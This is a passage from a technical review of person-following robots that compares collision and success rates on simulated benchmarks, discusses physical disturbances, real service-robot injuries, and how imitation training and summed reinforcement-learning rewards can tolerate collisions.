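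Better tracking can lead to more collisions. *ABot-N1* (2026) raised an earlier model's following rate from 75.4% to 84.4% in episodes with distractors, but collisions also rose. *TRACE* (2026) found the same after training a small VLA model with PPO, and explains that some episodes that used to end when the robot lost the target now lasted long enough to end in contact.

### The measurement is already old

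Even when the robot sees the right person and measures the distance correctly, the measurement is out of date by the time the robot acts on it. For large models, computation alone causes a significant delay. On the Go2's onboard computer, Gong and colleagues measured an average of 357 ms per decision for LightNav-0, a VLA model with four billion parameters, and 100 ms for their own, much smaller policy. If the robot and the person approach each other at 1 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 71 cm with LightNav-0 and 20 cm with the smaller policy before the robot can begin to respond.

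Timings from a desktop computer can understate how long a model takes on the robot. A third model, MiniCPM-RobotTrack, took 94 ms on a powerful graphics card but 210 ms on the robot.

In the indoor trials, LightNav-0 lost the person, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the delay. It didn't hit the person, but the same delay would have mattered just as much if the person had turned back toward the robot. OmTrackVLA had a delay of only 121 ms and still stopped too close to the person, so fast computation evidently doesn't help if the policy stops the robot in the wrong place.

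Several of these faults can occur at once. Ye and colleagues give the example of a doorway, where people queue, block the robot's view of the target and leave the robot little room to move. The target also slows down there, while the robot's view of it is blocked.

### When something else moves the robot

A policy also relies on the robot moving as commanded. In half of the 66 episodes where the robot fell too far behind under Gong and colleagues' policy, it ended up almost stationary while the policy was still commanding it to drive forward. In one of these episodes, the robot had tried to follow the person through an opening that looked wide enough in the image but was too narrow.

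Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied the opposite case, where the robot moves without a command. They tested three VLA models in simulation: Uni-NaVid (seven billion parameters), LightNav-0 (four billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion). Each model controlled a four-legged Spot robot with one camera and followed a person through 2,102 episodes in scanned buildings and artificial interiors.

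After each commanded step, the simulator shifted or turned the robot's body by an extra amount. It never altered the image itself, so the camera showed the movement as it would on a real robot. There were three continuous disturbances:

- *Current* pushed the robot in one fixed direction, as a slope or a moving floor would.
- *Veer* turned it slightly to the same side whenever it drove, like a worn wheel.
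- *Gust* pushed it in changing directions, like wind or uneven ground.

At the highest of four strengths, a push was about 9 cm per step and a turn 4.3°, which is 48% of a normal step or turn for Uni-NaVid. The table gives the results at that strength, averaged over all scenes. A collision again means the robot came within 0.5 m of the target.

| Model | Disturbance | Success rate | Following rate | Collision rate |
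|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | None | 62% | 73% | 5.2% |
| | Current | 21% | 58% | 9.9% |
| | Veer | 29% | 59% | 6.1% |
| | Gust | 39% | 65% | 8.8% |
| LightNav-0 | None | 92% | 90% | 2.8% |
| | Current | 48% | 67% | 6.2% |
| | Veer | 85% | 82% | 3.4% |
| | Gust | 75% | 80% | 6.5% |
| OmTrackVLA | None | 78% | 84% | 3.8% |
| | Current | 32% | 62% | 8.4% |
| | Veer | 16% | 50% | 8.2% |
| | Gust | 52% | 74% | 12.6% |

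Collisions became more common in every case, though they account for only a small part of the drop in success. The *current* disturbance roughly doubled the collision rate of all three models. LightNav-0 still performed well under *veer*, which severely degraded OmTrackVLA's performance, so testing with only one disturbance could rank the models wrongly.

Of the disturbances, *gust* harmed OmTrackVLA's following the least but caused the most collisions. The robot kept a success rate of 52%, but its collision rate more than tripled. This is probably because pushes in changing directions largely cancel out, so the robot stays near the person, where one badly timed push is enough to bring it too close. A steady push or turn is more likely to carry it away from the person.

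Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested what happens when a bump turns the robot until the person is out of view. They waited until the model was following with the person near the centre of the image, then rotated the robot by up to 85°, either in one step or over three to five steps. A sudden 85° rotation reduced Uni-NaVid's success by 81% from its normal level, LightNav-0's by 91% and OmTrackVLA's by 95%. Gradual rotation did less harm, particularly to LightNav-0, which lost 44% and often turned back while the person was still in view.

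After a sudden rotation, the models' first turn was towards the lost person only slightly more often than chance. Yet Zlotnikov and colleagues could read the direction of the rotation from each model's internal state just before it chose its action. Altering that part of the state hardly changed the turn, because the turn depended mainly on where the person appeared in the image. A simple script that received the true direction recovered most of the success that LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA had lost.

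Zlotnikov and colleagues also improved Uni-NaVid by training it further on examples with random rotations, using 1.7% as much data as its original training. Success rose by 5 to 8 percentage points after a sudden loss and by 12 to 22 after a gradual one, and it did not fall in undisturbed episodes. The version that improved most describes in words how the robot has moved and which side the person is on before choosing its action.

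All of this took place in simulation, and the disturbances only repositioned the robot. A real bump also shakes the camera and can make the robot stumble, so these figures don't predict how often a physical robot would hit somebody.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

Well-documented injuries in which a robot struck the person it was following are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that these products are safe. Recall notices and regulators' files on camera drones, golf caddies, robot luggage and four-legged robots may hold cases that never reached the news or the research literature, and minor knocks to the heel probably go unreported.

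Injuries caused by other robots are better documented, though none of the following cases involved a follower and its target. People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), an article on who is liable for such injuries, describes how a robot dog hurt a two-year-old girl in Wuhan in June 2026. She had crouched down to play with it outside a robot shop when it hit her forehead. Her family says another child was steering it and the staff gave no warning. The shop says its staff normally tell children to keep their distance, and that it doesn't know exactly what happened.

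Restaurant robots, which drive to a table instead of following anyone, have also hit children. In Chaozhou in March 2024, one knocked over a child under four who was running through the restaurant and cut the child's left brow. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan. The court ordered the restaurant to bear half of the loss. The restaurant couldn't show that it had taken enough care, but the child's guardian had also been careless.

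김 (2026) reported in *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중* that a child suffered second-degree burns in a South Korean restaurant in November 2026 after colliding with a robot carrying hot soup. The child had looked back for a moment as the robot came closer. According to the parent, the soup had no cover. The case resembles following in at least one respect, because a person who is looking the other way can't get out of the robot's path.

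### Why the cause is hard to establish

A robot may roll into somebody's legs because it misjudged the distance, tracked the wrong person or acted on an image that was half a second old. These faults look much the same on video, so an investigator would need to know what the robot measured, when it did so and which command it sent to the motors.

The company usually holds the robot's technical data and operating logs. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted by People's Daily, says injured people have difficulty obtaining them, which makes it harder to prove the cause or show who was at fault. Different companies may also have developed, built, maintained and operated the robot, and each can blame another.

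Sometimes the only explanation for an accident comes from people with an interest in who is blamed. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot ran into a glass panel, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organizers said that a member of the exhibitor's staff had pressed forward instead of reverse. The manufacturer added that the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors, and that the robot's quality was not to blame. These explanations may well be true, but a visitor could not have checked them.

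Under guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, people who can't obtain evidence themselves may ask the court to collect it, and the court can also do so on its own initiative where necessary. This only helps if the company kept the data. Local rules in Hangzhou, in force since May 2026, encourage companies to give each robot a code and record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal, but these records wouldn't show what the robot measured in the second before it hit somebody.

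Even a complete log may not show why a learned follower got too close. A classical controller can record its distance estimate at every step, and an investigator can compare the estimate with the video. TrackVLA never outputs a distance, so its log would contain images and waypoints. The investigator could see that it drove too close, but not whether it had misjudged the distance or had learned to follow at too short a distance.

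## How following and collisions are scored

Most of the success and collision rates in the previous section come from EVT-Bench, a simulated test that Wang and colleagues released with TrackVLA in 2025. EVT stands for embodied visual tracking, researchers' term for following someone with a robot's own camera. Researchers report EVT-Bench scores for most new learned followers, so which of them look safe depends largely on the benchmark's definitions.

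### One episode of EVT-Bench

EVT-Bench runs in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of indoor spaces. Wang and colleagues created 100 human figures with varied bodies and clothes, and reserved 101 of the 804 scenes for testing.

For each episode, the software picks a walking route with a start, an end and up to two points in between, each more than 3 m from the next. It places the robot near the start, facing the person to within 30°, so the person is usually in view from the first image. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) calls this a key assumption of the benchmark. At every step the robot gets a new image and returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The person walks at 1 to 1.5 m/s, with pauses. The episode ends when the person reaches the end of the route or the robot collides with them.

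There are three settings, each with 1,405 test episodes:

- *Single-target*: only one person is present, and the instruction is as simple as "follow the man".
- *Distractor*: other people walk routes that cross the target's as much as possible, and the instruction describes the target's appearance.
- *Ambiguous*: the instruction is "follow the first person you see", so the robot has to remember who that was. Wang and colleagues write that the distractors look identical to the target here, whereas *USS* (2026) describes the setting as the distractor episodes with a different instruction.

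### What the three scores count

The success rate is the share of episodes that end with the robot facing the target from 1 to 3 m away. A robot can therefore lose the person for half the walk and still succeed if it catches up by the end.

The following rate is the share of time steps in which the robot successfully tracks the target. Wang and colleagues don't define successful tracking for a single step, but *TRACE* counts a step as successful when the robot is in the following band.

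The collision rate is the share of episodes that end because the robot collided with the target, which in practice means coming within 0.5 m. Success requires the robot to be farther away than that, so no episode counts as both a success and a collision. In episodes with distractors, TrackVLA succeeded 57.6% of the time and collided 5.8% of the time. In the remaining 36.6%, the robot finished too far away, facing the wrong way, or between 0.5 and 1 m from the person.

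A high following rate doesn't guarantee a high success rate. The smaller version of Qwen-RobotNav, a general navigation model, followed a single target 90.0% of the time but succeeded in 77.4% of episodes. TrackVLA followed 78.6% of the time and succeeded in 85.1% of episodes. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) suggests that its model follows more tightly but is more conservative in declaring success. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' definition, under which the robot doesn't declare success and is judged only on its final position.

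Collisions explain part of the gap. A collision ends the episode, so the rest of the walk doesn't lower the following rate. A robot that follows perfectly for ten seconds and then drives into the person scores almost 100% for following in that episode.

### The published scores

The table lists percentage scores for single-camera systems, ordered by success with distractors. TrackWAM is Gong and colleagues' policy, and RepNav comes from *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026). ReferTrack chooses the target from numbered boxes around the people it detects. IBVS is a classical system that steers by the target's position in the image. The two TrackVLA models date from 2025.

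| System | Success, single target | Collisions, single target | Success, distractors | Following, distractors | Collisions, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackWAM | 92.2 | 0.7 | 84.3 | 80 | 5.2 |
| LightNav-0 | 91.7 | 1.9 | 82.6 | 80 | 4.6 |
| ReferTrack | 89.4 | 1.6 | 73.3 | 82 | 7.6 |
| DobotTrack | 90.2 | 3.6 | 72.5 | 83 | 8.3 |
| RepNav | 87.1 | 4.6 | 68.3 | 86 | 11.9 |
| TrackVLA++ | 86.0 | 2.1 | 66.5 | 69 | 4.7 |
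| TrackVLA | 85.1 | 1.7 | 57.6 | 63 | 5.8 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 28 | 6.1 |

Ranking the systems by collisions gives a different order. In episodes with distractors, TrackVLA++ moves from sixth place to second. IBVS, which succeeds in about one episode in ten, collides less often than ReferTrack, DobotTrack and RepNav. *LightNav-0* (2026) does well on both measures, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

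The three systems with the highest following rates also have the three highest collision rates, in the same order. This may be because staying close creates more chances for contact, but eight systems that differ in almost every way aren't enough to prove it. Collision rates vary widely among systems with several cameras. ABot-N1 followed for 84.4% of the time and collided in 17.9% of episodes, while CoMaTrack followed for 80.5% and collided in 2.1%.

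The ranking by collision rate also changes with the setting. TrackVLA collides less often than DobotTrack when there are distractors and a clear description. With ambiguous instructions, TrackVLA collides in 17.1% of episodes, compared with 6.6% for DobotTrack.

Some collision rates are missing. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* reports a 61.4% success rate with distractors for its model, NavFoM, but no collision rate, and later papers print a dash in the collision column. For Qwen-RobotNav, the published comparisons include collision rates only for the single-target setting, where its two versions collided in 6.4% and 5.7% of episodes. LightNav-0 has no published result for ambiguous instructions.

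Scores from different papers may also come from different test programs or different versions of a model. Wang and colleagues report that Uni-NaVid collided in 41.9% of single-target episodes. The comparison in *DobotTrack* lists 12.6%, and Zlotnikov and colleagues measured 5.2% in their undisturbed runs, about an eighth of the first figure. The *DobotTrack* entry is for a version also trained on general navigation data, and Zlotnikov and colleagues used a different set of episodes. These differences may explain much of the spread. For this reason, *TRACE* lists other groups' published scores separately from its own and doesn't compare the two.

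### What the collision rate leaves out

A robot that loses its target early can have a low collision rate, as the simple tracker in the previous section did. A rough correction is to count only the episodes that ended in success or a collision, since the robot was still with the person at the end of those. IBVS collided in 37% of the distractor episodes counted this way, TrackVLA in 9% and LightNav-0 in 5%. When all episodes are counted, IBVS and TrackVLA have almost the same collision rate.

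A robot that loses its target can still have a high collision rate. PoliFormer, a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 2.6% of distractor episodes and collided in 44.5%.

The collision rate also doesn't measure how hard any contact was. Moving slowly to within 0.5 m of someone counts the same as driving into them at full speed. Near misses don't count, so a robot could stay 0.6 m behind the person for the whole walk and have a collision rate of zero. Its following rate would drop, but no more than if it had been 8 m away.

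The collision rate also doesn't show who walked into whom. Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026), in *VLX-Go*, sorted their robot's collisions by its average forward speed over the last 15 recorded steps, or about 1.5 seconds. Before a final round of training, the robot had 371 collisions across the three settings. In 208 of them, its average forward speed was below 0.15 m/s, which means it was moving slowly, standing still or reversing. Some of these people may have walked into a robot that was moving out of the way. But the average can hide a short lunge at the end, and Lee and colleagues say the categories don't establish responsibility.

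Some contacts may be very hard to avoid in this simulator. The oracle that produced VLX-Go's training examples had access to everyone's true position and still collided in about 5% of distractor episodes, though it may simply have been poor at avoiding collisions.

Collision figures mostly leave out bystanders. Wang and colleagues count only collisions with the target, and later work such as *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) keeps that definition. A robot could therefore bump into bystanders and still get a perfect score for the episode. The logs that Lee and colleagues analysed don't record which person the robot hit, so they can't be used to tell how often this happens.

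The collision rate is also per episode, which makes it hard to relate to daily use. A rate of 5% means one collision in every 20 walks, some only a few metres long. Converting this into collisions per hour would require the duration of every episode.

Finally, the simulated score may not reflect how the complete robot performs. When Wang and colleagues ran TrackVLA on a four-legged robot, they added obstacle avoidance based on a laser scanner, which may well have prevented collisions that the policy alone would have caused. In their outdoor comparison with a commercial drone, they report success rates for ten runs at each of three difficulty levels, but no collision rates.

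### Faults in the test program

Lee and colleagues found that EVT-Bench's public test program set up the human figures and the target's identity only for the first episode of each run. In later episodes, the wrong people could appear, or the program could treat the wrong person as the target. They corrected both problems and cleared starting positions left over from the previous episode.

*TRACE* reports a similar fault, in which the program carried information from one episode into the next. Correcting it changed the distractor and ambiguous scores by several percentage points, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring systems in the table. Scores from the original program therefore can't be safely compared with scores from a corrected version. *TRACE* also used 1,380 episodes per setting instead of 1,405.

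Results vary even when the program and the model stay the same. When Lee and colleagues retested one model, about 23% of the episodes changed outcome, or roughly 320 episodes in a set of 1,405.

The totals change much less because most of these reversals cancel out. If changes in either direction are equally likely, 320 changes typically leave a net difference of about 18 episodes, or 1.3 percentage points. Other groups' results are consistent with this. In *TRACE*, repeated tests of an unchanged policy differed by up to 2.7 points in success and 1.4 points in collisions. Zlotnikov and colleagues saw success change by less than one point, even when they ran the episodes in reverse order.

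A difference of 1.4 percentage points is small relative to a success rate of 80%, but it is more than a quarter of a collision rate of 5%. With distractors, LightNav-0 had about 65 collisions and TrackWAM about 73, a difference too small to show which collides less often. RepNav had about 167, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap.

### Follow-Bench: testing the motion alone

A collision in EVT-Bench can result from poor vision or poor driving. Follow-Bench, which Ye and colleagues released in 2025, removes most of the vision problem to test planners, the programs that choose the robot's motion. Its simulator is two-dimensional and represents people as circles 60 cm across. The planner gets the exact position of everyone the robot has a clear view of.

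The scenarios vary three things:

- *The target's route*, which can include U-turns, figures of eight and sharp corners.
- *The crowd*, with 5 to 30 people who circle, wander or cross the target's path.
- *The layout*, which can be a corridor, a doorway, an intersection or a cluttered room.

Ye and colleagues ran every variation 100 times, varying how the other people moved. A run succeeds only if the robot avoids hitting anything, including bystanders and walls, and either has the target in view at the end or finds them again soon afterwards.

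They also record the share of runs without a collision and the share of time the target is visible. Their comfort measures include how smoothly the robot moves and how long it spends in the target's personal zone, which corresponds to about 1.1 to 1.85 m between the centres of their robot and the person. A robot following at 2.5 m would score well in EVT-Bench but earn no credit for comfort here.

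The comparison covered six planners. One models the target as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. Two evaluate a set of possible speeds and choose the best. The other three use model predictive control (MPC) and had the highest success rates.

The MPC version that follows the target's predicted path was the best planner in crowds and tight layouts. It brakes when the prediction becomes uncertain, which helped it avoid collisions among other people. This braking made it worse on routes with sharp turns, because the robot stopped when it needed to move quickly to a new position. It also took the longest to compute, averaging 107 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for the force-based planner.

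For the other two MPC planners, almost every failure in crowds and tight layouts was a collision. Learned followers in EVT-Bench fail mostly in other ways, usually by losing the target. Follow-Bench gives the planner the exact positions of visible people and counts contact with anything as a collision, which helps explain the difference.

Ye and colleagues also varied the following distance from 1 to 2.5 m. In corridors, doorways and other tight layouts, the MPC planners did worse at 1, 2 and 2.5 m than at the default of 1.5 m. At the longer distances, the position the robot was trying to reach sometimes lay close to a wall, so staying farther from the target can make a collision with something else more likely. In open crowds, distance mattered less, and two of the planners sometimes did better from farther away because they had more room to manoeuvre.

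The robot's position relative to the target made a larger difference. Robots that stayed beside the target succeeded in fewer than 30% of runs in tight layouts, at every width and level of clutter tested. People often find this position more comfortable, so a planner that scores well for safety may follow from a position its user likes less.

The results depend on simulated pedestrians, who behave more uniformly than real ones. Ye and colleagues also tried two of the MPC planners on a wheeled robot. When someone suddenly cut in, both planners avoided the person by reversing or going round them, but only once the person was already in the way.

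### Tests that cover other parts of the task

Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps in EVT-Bench. *VP-EVT* (2026) introduces OccEVT-Bench, which focuses on blocked views. It records the longest time the robot goes without seeing the target, and separates cases where something blocked the view from cases where the person left the image. Gong and colleagues built ForkTrack-Bench, where several episodes begin identically until the target either goes straight or turns. This tests whether a policy reacts to what the person does or has only learned the most common route.

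*UESF-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the target out of sight. The robot has to find the person from a description and then follow them. The test has 3,085 episodes in 157 scenes that the models never saw in training. The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the robot collides with a person at least once during the following phase, so episodes in which the robot never finds its target can't raise it.

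Yu and colleagues tested three versions of one model. The simplest used the same output layers for searching and following. With only the target present, it succeeded in 4% of episodes and collided in 7%. The best version had separate layers for the two tasks and learned during training when to switch between them. It succeeded in 35% of episodes but collided in 32%. With two to seven distractors, it succeeded in 20% and collided in 33%.

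Yu and colleagues argue that the higher collision rate should be read together with the better success and search results. This is fair when comparing the versions, because the weaker ones probably had far fewer chances to hit anyone. But with distractors present, the best version was more likely to hit somebody than to complete the task, so it still isn't safe.

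## Training by demonstration and by a single reward

A learned policy has no single parameter that sets its distance from the person, so it has to learn a safe distance in training, usually from an oracle's demonstrations or from a reward.

### Copying an oracle

VLX-Go, which Lee and colleagues described in October 2026, learns by copying an oracle that computes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate from the true positions in the simulator. They ran the oracle in EVT-Bench's three settings and recorded the robot's camera images and movements ten times a second. They collected 19,532 episodes: 6,906 with a single person, 6,229 with distractors and 6,397 with ambiguous instructions. The test episodes are separate from these.

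Each training example contains a description of the target, the last 32 images (about three seconds) and the path the oracle's robot took next. The path is eight waypoints 0.1 seconds apart, covering the next 0.8 seconds. The network proposes eight waypoints of its own, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sets.

This error doesn't depend on direction, so a waypoint 20 cm too close to the person adds as much to it as one 20 cm too far away, even if the robot would touch the person at the closer one. The oracle backs off when it is within 1.2 m of the target, but it still collided in 5.17% of distractor episodes and 5.00% of ambiguous ones, so a perfect copy of it would collide just as often.

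Designers can leave the oracle's failures out of the training data. The public code for *OpenTrackVLA* (called OmTrackVLA by Lee and colleagues), Om AI Lab's predecessor to VLX-Go, has an option to use only successful episodes. This removes the recorded collisions, but the remaining examples still come from the same control rule.

Before training VLX-Go to follow people, Lee and colleagues trained it on captioned images and general questions about pictures. They expected it to pick out the right person more reliably if it had already learned to connect words with images. VLX-Go succeeded in 55.80% of distractor episodes, compared with 41.54% for OmTrackVLA, but its collision rate was slightly higher, at 12.10% compared with 11.31%. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the earlier training helped.

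### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

An oracle with perfect information rarely gets into difficulty, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A policy trained on them makes small errors. For example, it may turn slightly late, letting the person drift towards the edge of the image. The recordings contain few views like this, so the policy's next command is likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

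Lee and colleagues addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The trained policy drives the robot in the simulator, and at every step the oracle computes the command it would have given from the same position. The simulator carries out the policy's command and stores the oracle's as the correct answer. Training then continues on a mixture of old and new examples. For VLX-Go, 20% of the 390,000 examples came from the policy's own driving and the rest from the original recordings.

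The oracle has access to the person's position even when the camera can't see them, so its label is still a command to pursue when the robot has lost its target. The policy trained on these labels learned to accelerate with no one in view. Lee and colleagues found that this training sharply increased collisions, though they give no figure.

The squared error helps explain this, because when similar examples have different labels, the network minimizes it by predicting their average. If most images of an empty corridor come with a command to drive forward, the policy will drive forward in empty corridors, even when the target is just outside the image. If the person went left in half of the examples and right in the other half, the average path runs straight ahead, where the oracle never went.

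Lee and colleagues therefore kept a new example only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- *Framed*: the target is within the distance that counts as success and is well placed in the image.
- *Close range*: the robot is less than 1.2 m from the target. The oracle backs off here, so the label shows the policy how to increase the gap.
- *Recovery*: the policy had the target well framed for at least one second and then lost them. The examples run from that moment until the target is back in the frame, for at most two seconds.

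The recovery examples still include pursuit of a person the camera can't see. But the policy receives about three seconds of images, so two seconds after the person leaves view, some of those images still show the person and which way they were going.

The close-range condition doesn't require the person to be visible either. This omission is less dangerous because the label is a command to back away. A mistaken retreat usually leaves the robot farther behind, though it could back into a bystander, while a mistaken pursuit may end in contact with the target. Lee and colleagues did not test the conditions separately, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

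### Fewer collisions with distractors, more with ambiguous instructions

The table gives success and collision rates in percent for successive versions of the model and for VLX-Go's oracle.

| Version | Success, distractors | Collisions, distractors | Success, ambiguous | Collisions, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmTrackVLA, earlier | 33.6 | 8.84 | 39.6 | 6.38 |
| OmTrackVLA, later | 41.54 | 11.31 | 60.04 | 7.60 |
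| VLX-Go before correction | 55.80 | 12.10 | 60.64 | 9.40 |
| VLX-Go after correction | 58.22 | 10.11 | 60.93 | 10.39 |
| Oracle | 86.74 | 5.17 | 84.92 | 5.00 |

With distractors, the corrections raised the success rate from 55.80% to 58.22% and cut the collision rate from 12.10% to 10.11%, or from 170 episodes to 142. In the ambiguous setting, success barely changed and the collision rate rose from 9.40% to 10.39%, or from 132 episodes to 146. The published totals imply that collisions also rose in the single-target setting, from 69 to 74. Across all three settings, collisions fell only from 371 to 362.

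Some of these changes may be due to chance. If the tests before and after correction were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference of 28 collisions in about one comparison in ten, and a difference of 14 in more than one in three.

The evidence is stronger for collisions in which the robot was driving forward, at an average of at least 0.15 m/s just before contact. These are also the collisions a better policy is most likely to prevent. With distractors, they fell from 88 to 56, a drop that would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. Slower collisions, in which the person may have walked into the robot, rose from 82 to 86.

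In the ambiguous setting, however, forward collisions rose from 63 to 68. Lee and colleagues suggest the policy may have made better use of the target's description or learned better control at close range. The close-range examples can't be the whole explanation, because each setting supplied the same number of new examples and the benefit appeared in only one setting.

The text of Lee and colleagues' paper also misprints OmTrackVLA's collision rate in the ambiguous setting as 1.60%. The paper's table and Om AI Lab's project page both give 7.60%. The corrected VLX-Go therefore collides 2.8 percentage points more often than its predecessor in that setting, not 8.8.

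Even so, each version in the table succeeded more often in the ambiguous setting than the one before, but also collided more often. The comparison between OmTrackVLA and VLX-Go is uncertain because the OmTrackVLA scores exactly match those on the project page and may date from before Lee and colleagues repaired the test program.

After correction, VLX-Go still collided about twice as often as its oracle. Copying the oracle more closely could lower VLX-Go's collision rate to match, but the oracle itself collided in about one episode in 20. In a June 2026 article, Lee and colleagues left safety constraints to the controller that carries out the waypoints and named reducing collisions as an important goal for further work.

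### Adding up points for following and penalties for collisions

Reinforcement learning could in principle produce a safer follower than any available demonstration, because it doesn't copy an oracle. The designer can also state directly how bad a collision is. In most systems, this penalty is a negative number added to the reward for following.

Dewa (2021), in *Policy Integration for Person-Following Robot Training Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of summed reward to train a robot to approach a person. The robot gets a reward when it arrives and a penalty when it crashes, and either event ends the episode. Dewa noted that earlier person-following robots trained by reward still collided often, and thought this was because their designers had focused on the robot's position beside the person.

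Dewa also warned that a software package for this kind of training could fail to detect a collision that happens partway through an action. The controller receives no penalty for a collision that the simulator doesn't register.

In Nikdel and colleagues' reward for their follow-ahead robot, points for a good angle can partly offset the penalty for being too close. Ending the episode when the robot comes within 0.5 m of the person is a stronger deterrent, because the robot then receives no further reward.

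A robot that is losing points can score higher by ending the episode early. A robot stuck 0.9 m directly behind the person loses 0.35 points per step, or 1.75 points per second at five steps a second. Hitting the person subtracts 1 point but ends the episode, which stops further losses. A policy that could find no way to get ahead of the person would therefore score higher over several seconds by colliding than by staying behind.

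Nikdel and colleagues trained two versions with this reward and tested both on a real robot. One version set the robot's speeds directly and failed in 8 of 12 runs, mostly by hitting the person. The other chose a position for the robot to go to and left the driving to a conventional planner, which treated the person as a moving obstacle. This version completed all 12 runs.

Nikdel and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in movement between the real robot and the simulated one used in training. The reward could not correct for these differences because it is used only during training, whereas the planner was still running during the test.

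### A claim of strict priority

*Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vu and Liu, September 2026) describes a robot that moves in front of, beside or behind its user, depending on where there is room. Its policy chooses from up to 64 points on an ellipse around the person, and a separate controller drives the robot to the chosen point. The ellipse extends 1 m in front of and behind the person and 0.7 m to each side.

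They trained the policy with PPO, using a reward with three parts:

- *Tracking*: the robot gets +50 when it is within 0.75 m of the person. Farther away, it gains points for moving closer and loses them for moving away.
- *Smoothness*: it loses points for abrupt changes in the chosen position.
- *Collision*: it gets −200 when an obstacle is too close.

Training with a weighted sum compares totals, so enough tracking reward can make up for some additional risk of a collision, and the weights determine how much. Vu and Liu write that the policy "strictly prioritizes safety over all other criteria" because the penalty is so much larger than the tracking reward, but strict priority would mean that no amount of tracking could justify any additional risk.

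### When a risky move still pays

Suppose the robot can either wait, which earns nothing, or squeeze through a gap to reach the person. The move earns G if it succeeds and costs L if it ends in a collision, which happens with probability p. On average, the move pays when

(1 − p)G − pL > 0, or p < G/(G + L)

With G = 50 and L = 200, the limit is 20%. If the robot receives the tracking reward even when it collides, which the sum allows, the limit is 25% (50/200). In either case, a policy that maximizes this reward would therefore take a one-in-six chance of a collision.

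Vu and Liu's formula gives a reward at every step, so comparing one reward with one collision penalty understates the reward for tracking. The policy runs 30 times a second, so one second of tracking earns 1,500 points, enough to offset 7.5 collision penalties.

The result also depends on whether a collision ends the episode and on the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Vu and Liu state neither, so the table gives the limit under different assumptions. When the robot earns the reward at every step, the risky move gets it back to the person one second sooner than waiting would.

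| Assumptions | The risky move pays if the chance of a collision is below |
|---|---|
| Single reward, lost in a collision | 20% |
| Single reward, kept in a collision | 25% |
| Reward at every step, one penalty, episode continues | No limit: it pays even if a collision is certain |
| Reward at every step, penalty at every step for half a second, episode continues | 50% |
| Reward at every step, collision ends an episode with 10 seconds left | 9.9% |
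| Reward at every step, collision ends an episode with no time limit, discount factor 0.99 | 25% |

In the case with 10 seconds left, a robot that waits has nine seconds of tracking ahead of it, worth 13,500 points. A successful move gives it all ten seconds, worth 15,000, while a collision gives it −200 and nothing more. The two choices are equal when

15,000(1 − p) − 200p = 13,500

which gives p = 9.9%. With no collision penalty at all, the limit would be 10%, so the 200 points make almost no difference. The robot is deterred by losing the rest of its tracking reward, and this deterrent weakens as the episode runs out. With one second left, the risky move pays at any collision probability below 88%.

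A limit of 9.9% would be far too high for a robot in daily use. If such a choice came up once a minute, a policy that maximizes the reward could accept an average of one collision every ten minutes. A trained policy may be more or less cautious than this, because training rarely finds the exact maximum, but accepting that many collisions would still be consistent with maximizing the reward.

The calculation follows a method from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared three outcomes under published rewards for self-driving cars: leaving the car parked, completing the trip and crashing halfway. Crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked under seven of the nine rewards they could calculate, although one of the nine was for a racing game. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would have scored higher than staying parked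 for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do.

Knox and colleagues also treat an incomplete description of the reward as a warning sign. Of the ten papers they examined most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Vu and Liu likewise set their values "empirically".

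### How large the penalty would have to be

A finite penalty can give safety strict priority under some conditions. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that every action has a certain outcome and that an unsafe state is permanent, so that the robot gets −C at every step from then on. They also allow for states from which a violation is no longer avoidable, such as a car driving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. If the violation always follows within H steps, the best policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one exists, provided that

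C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for one step, and γ is the discount factor. If the rewards range from 0 to 50, γ is 0.99 and H is 30 steps, or one second for the companion robot, C has to exceed 17.6. This penalty repeats at every step, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of 17.6/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,760, nearly nine times Vu and Liu's figure of 200.

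Person following doesn't meet the first assumption. The same command may be safe if the person keeps walking and end in contact if they stop. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out the penalty needed when outcomes are partly random. The reward for reaching an unsafe state has to be below

(r_min − r_max) × D/c

where D is the longest average time, in steps, that any policy could take to finish an episode. The other quantity, c, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as they become more random.

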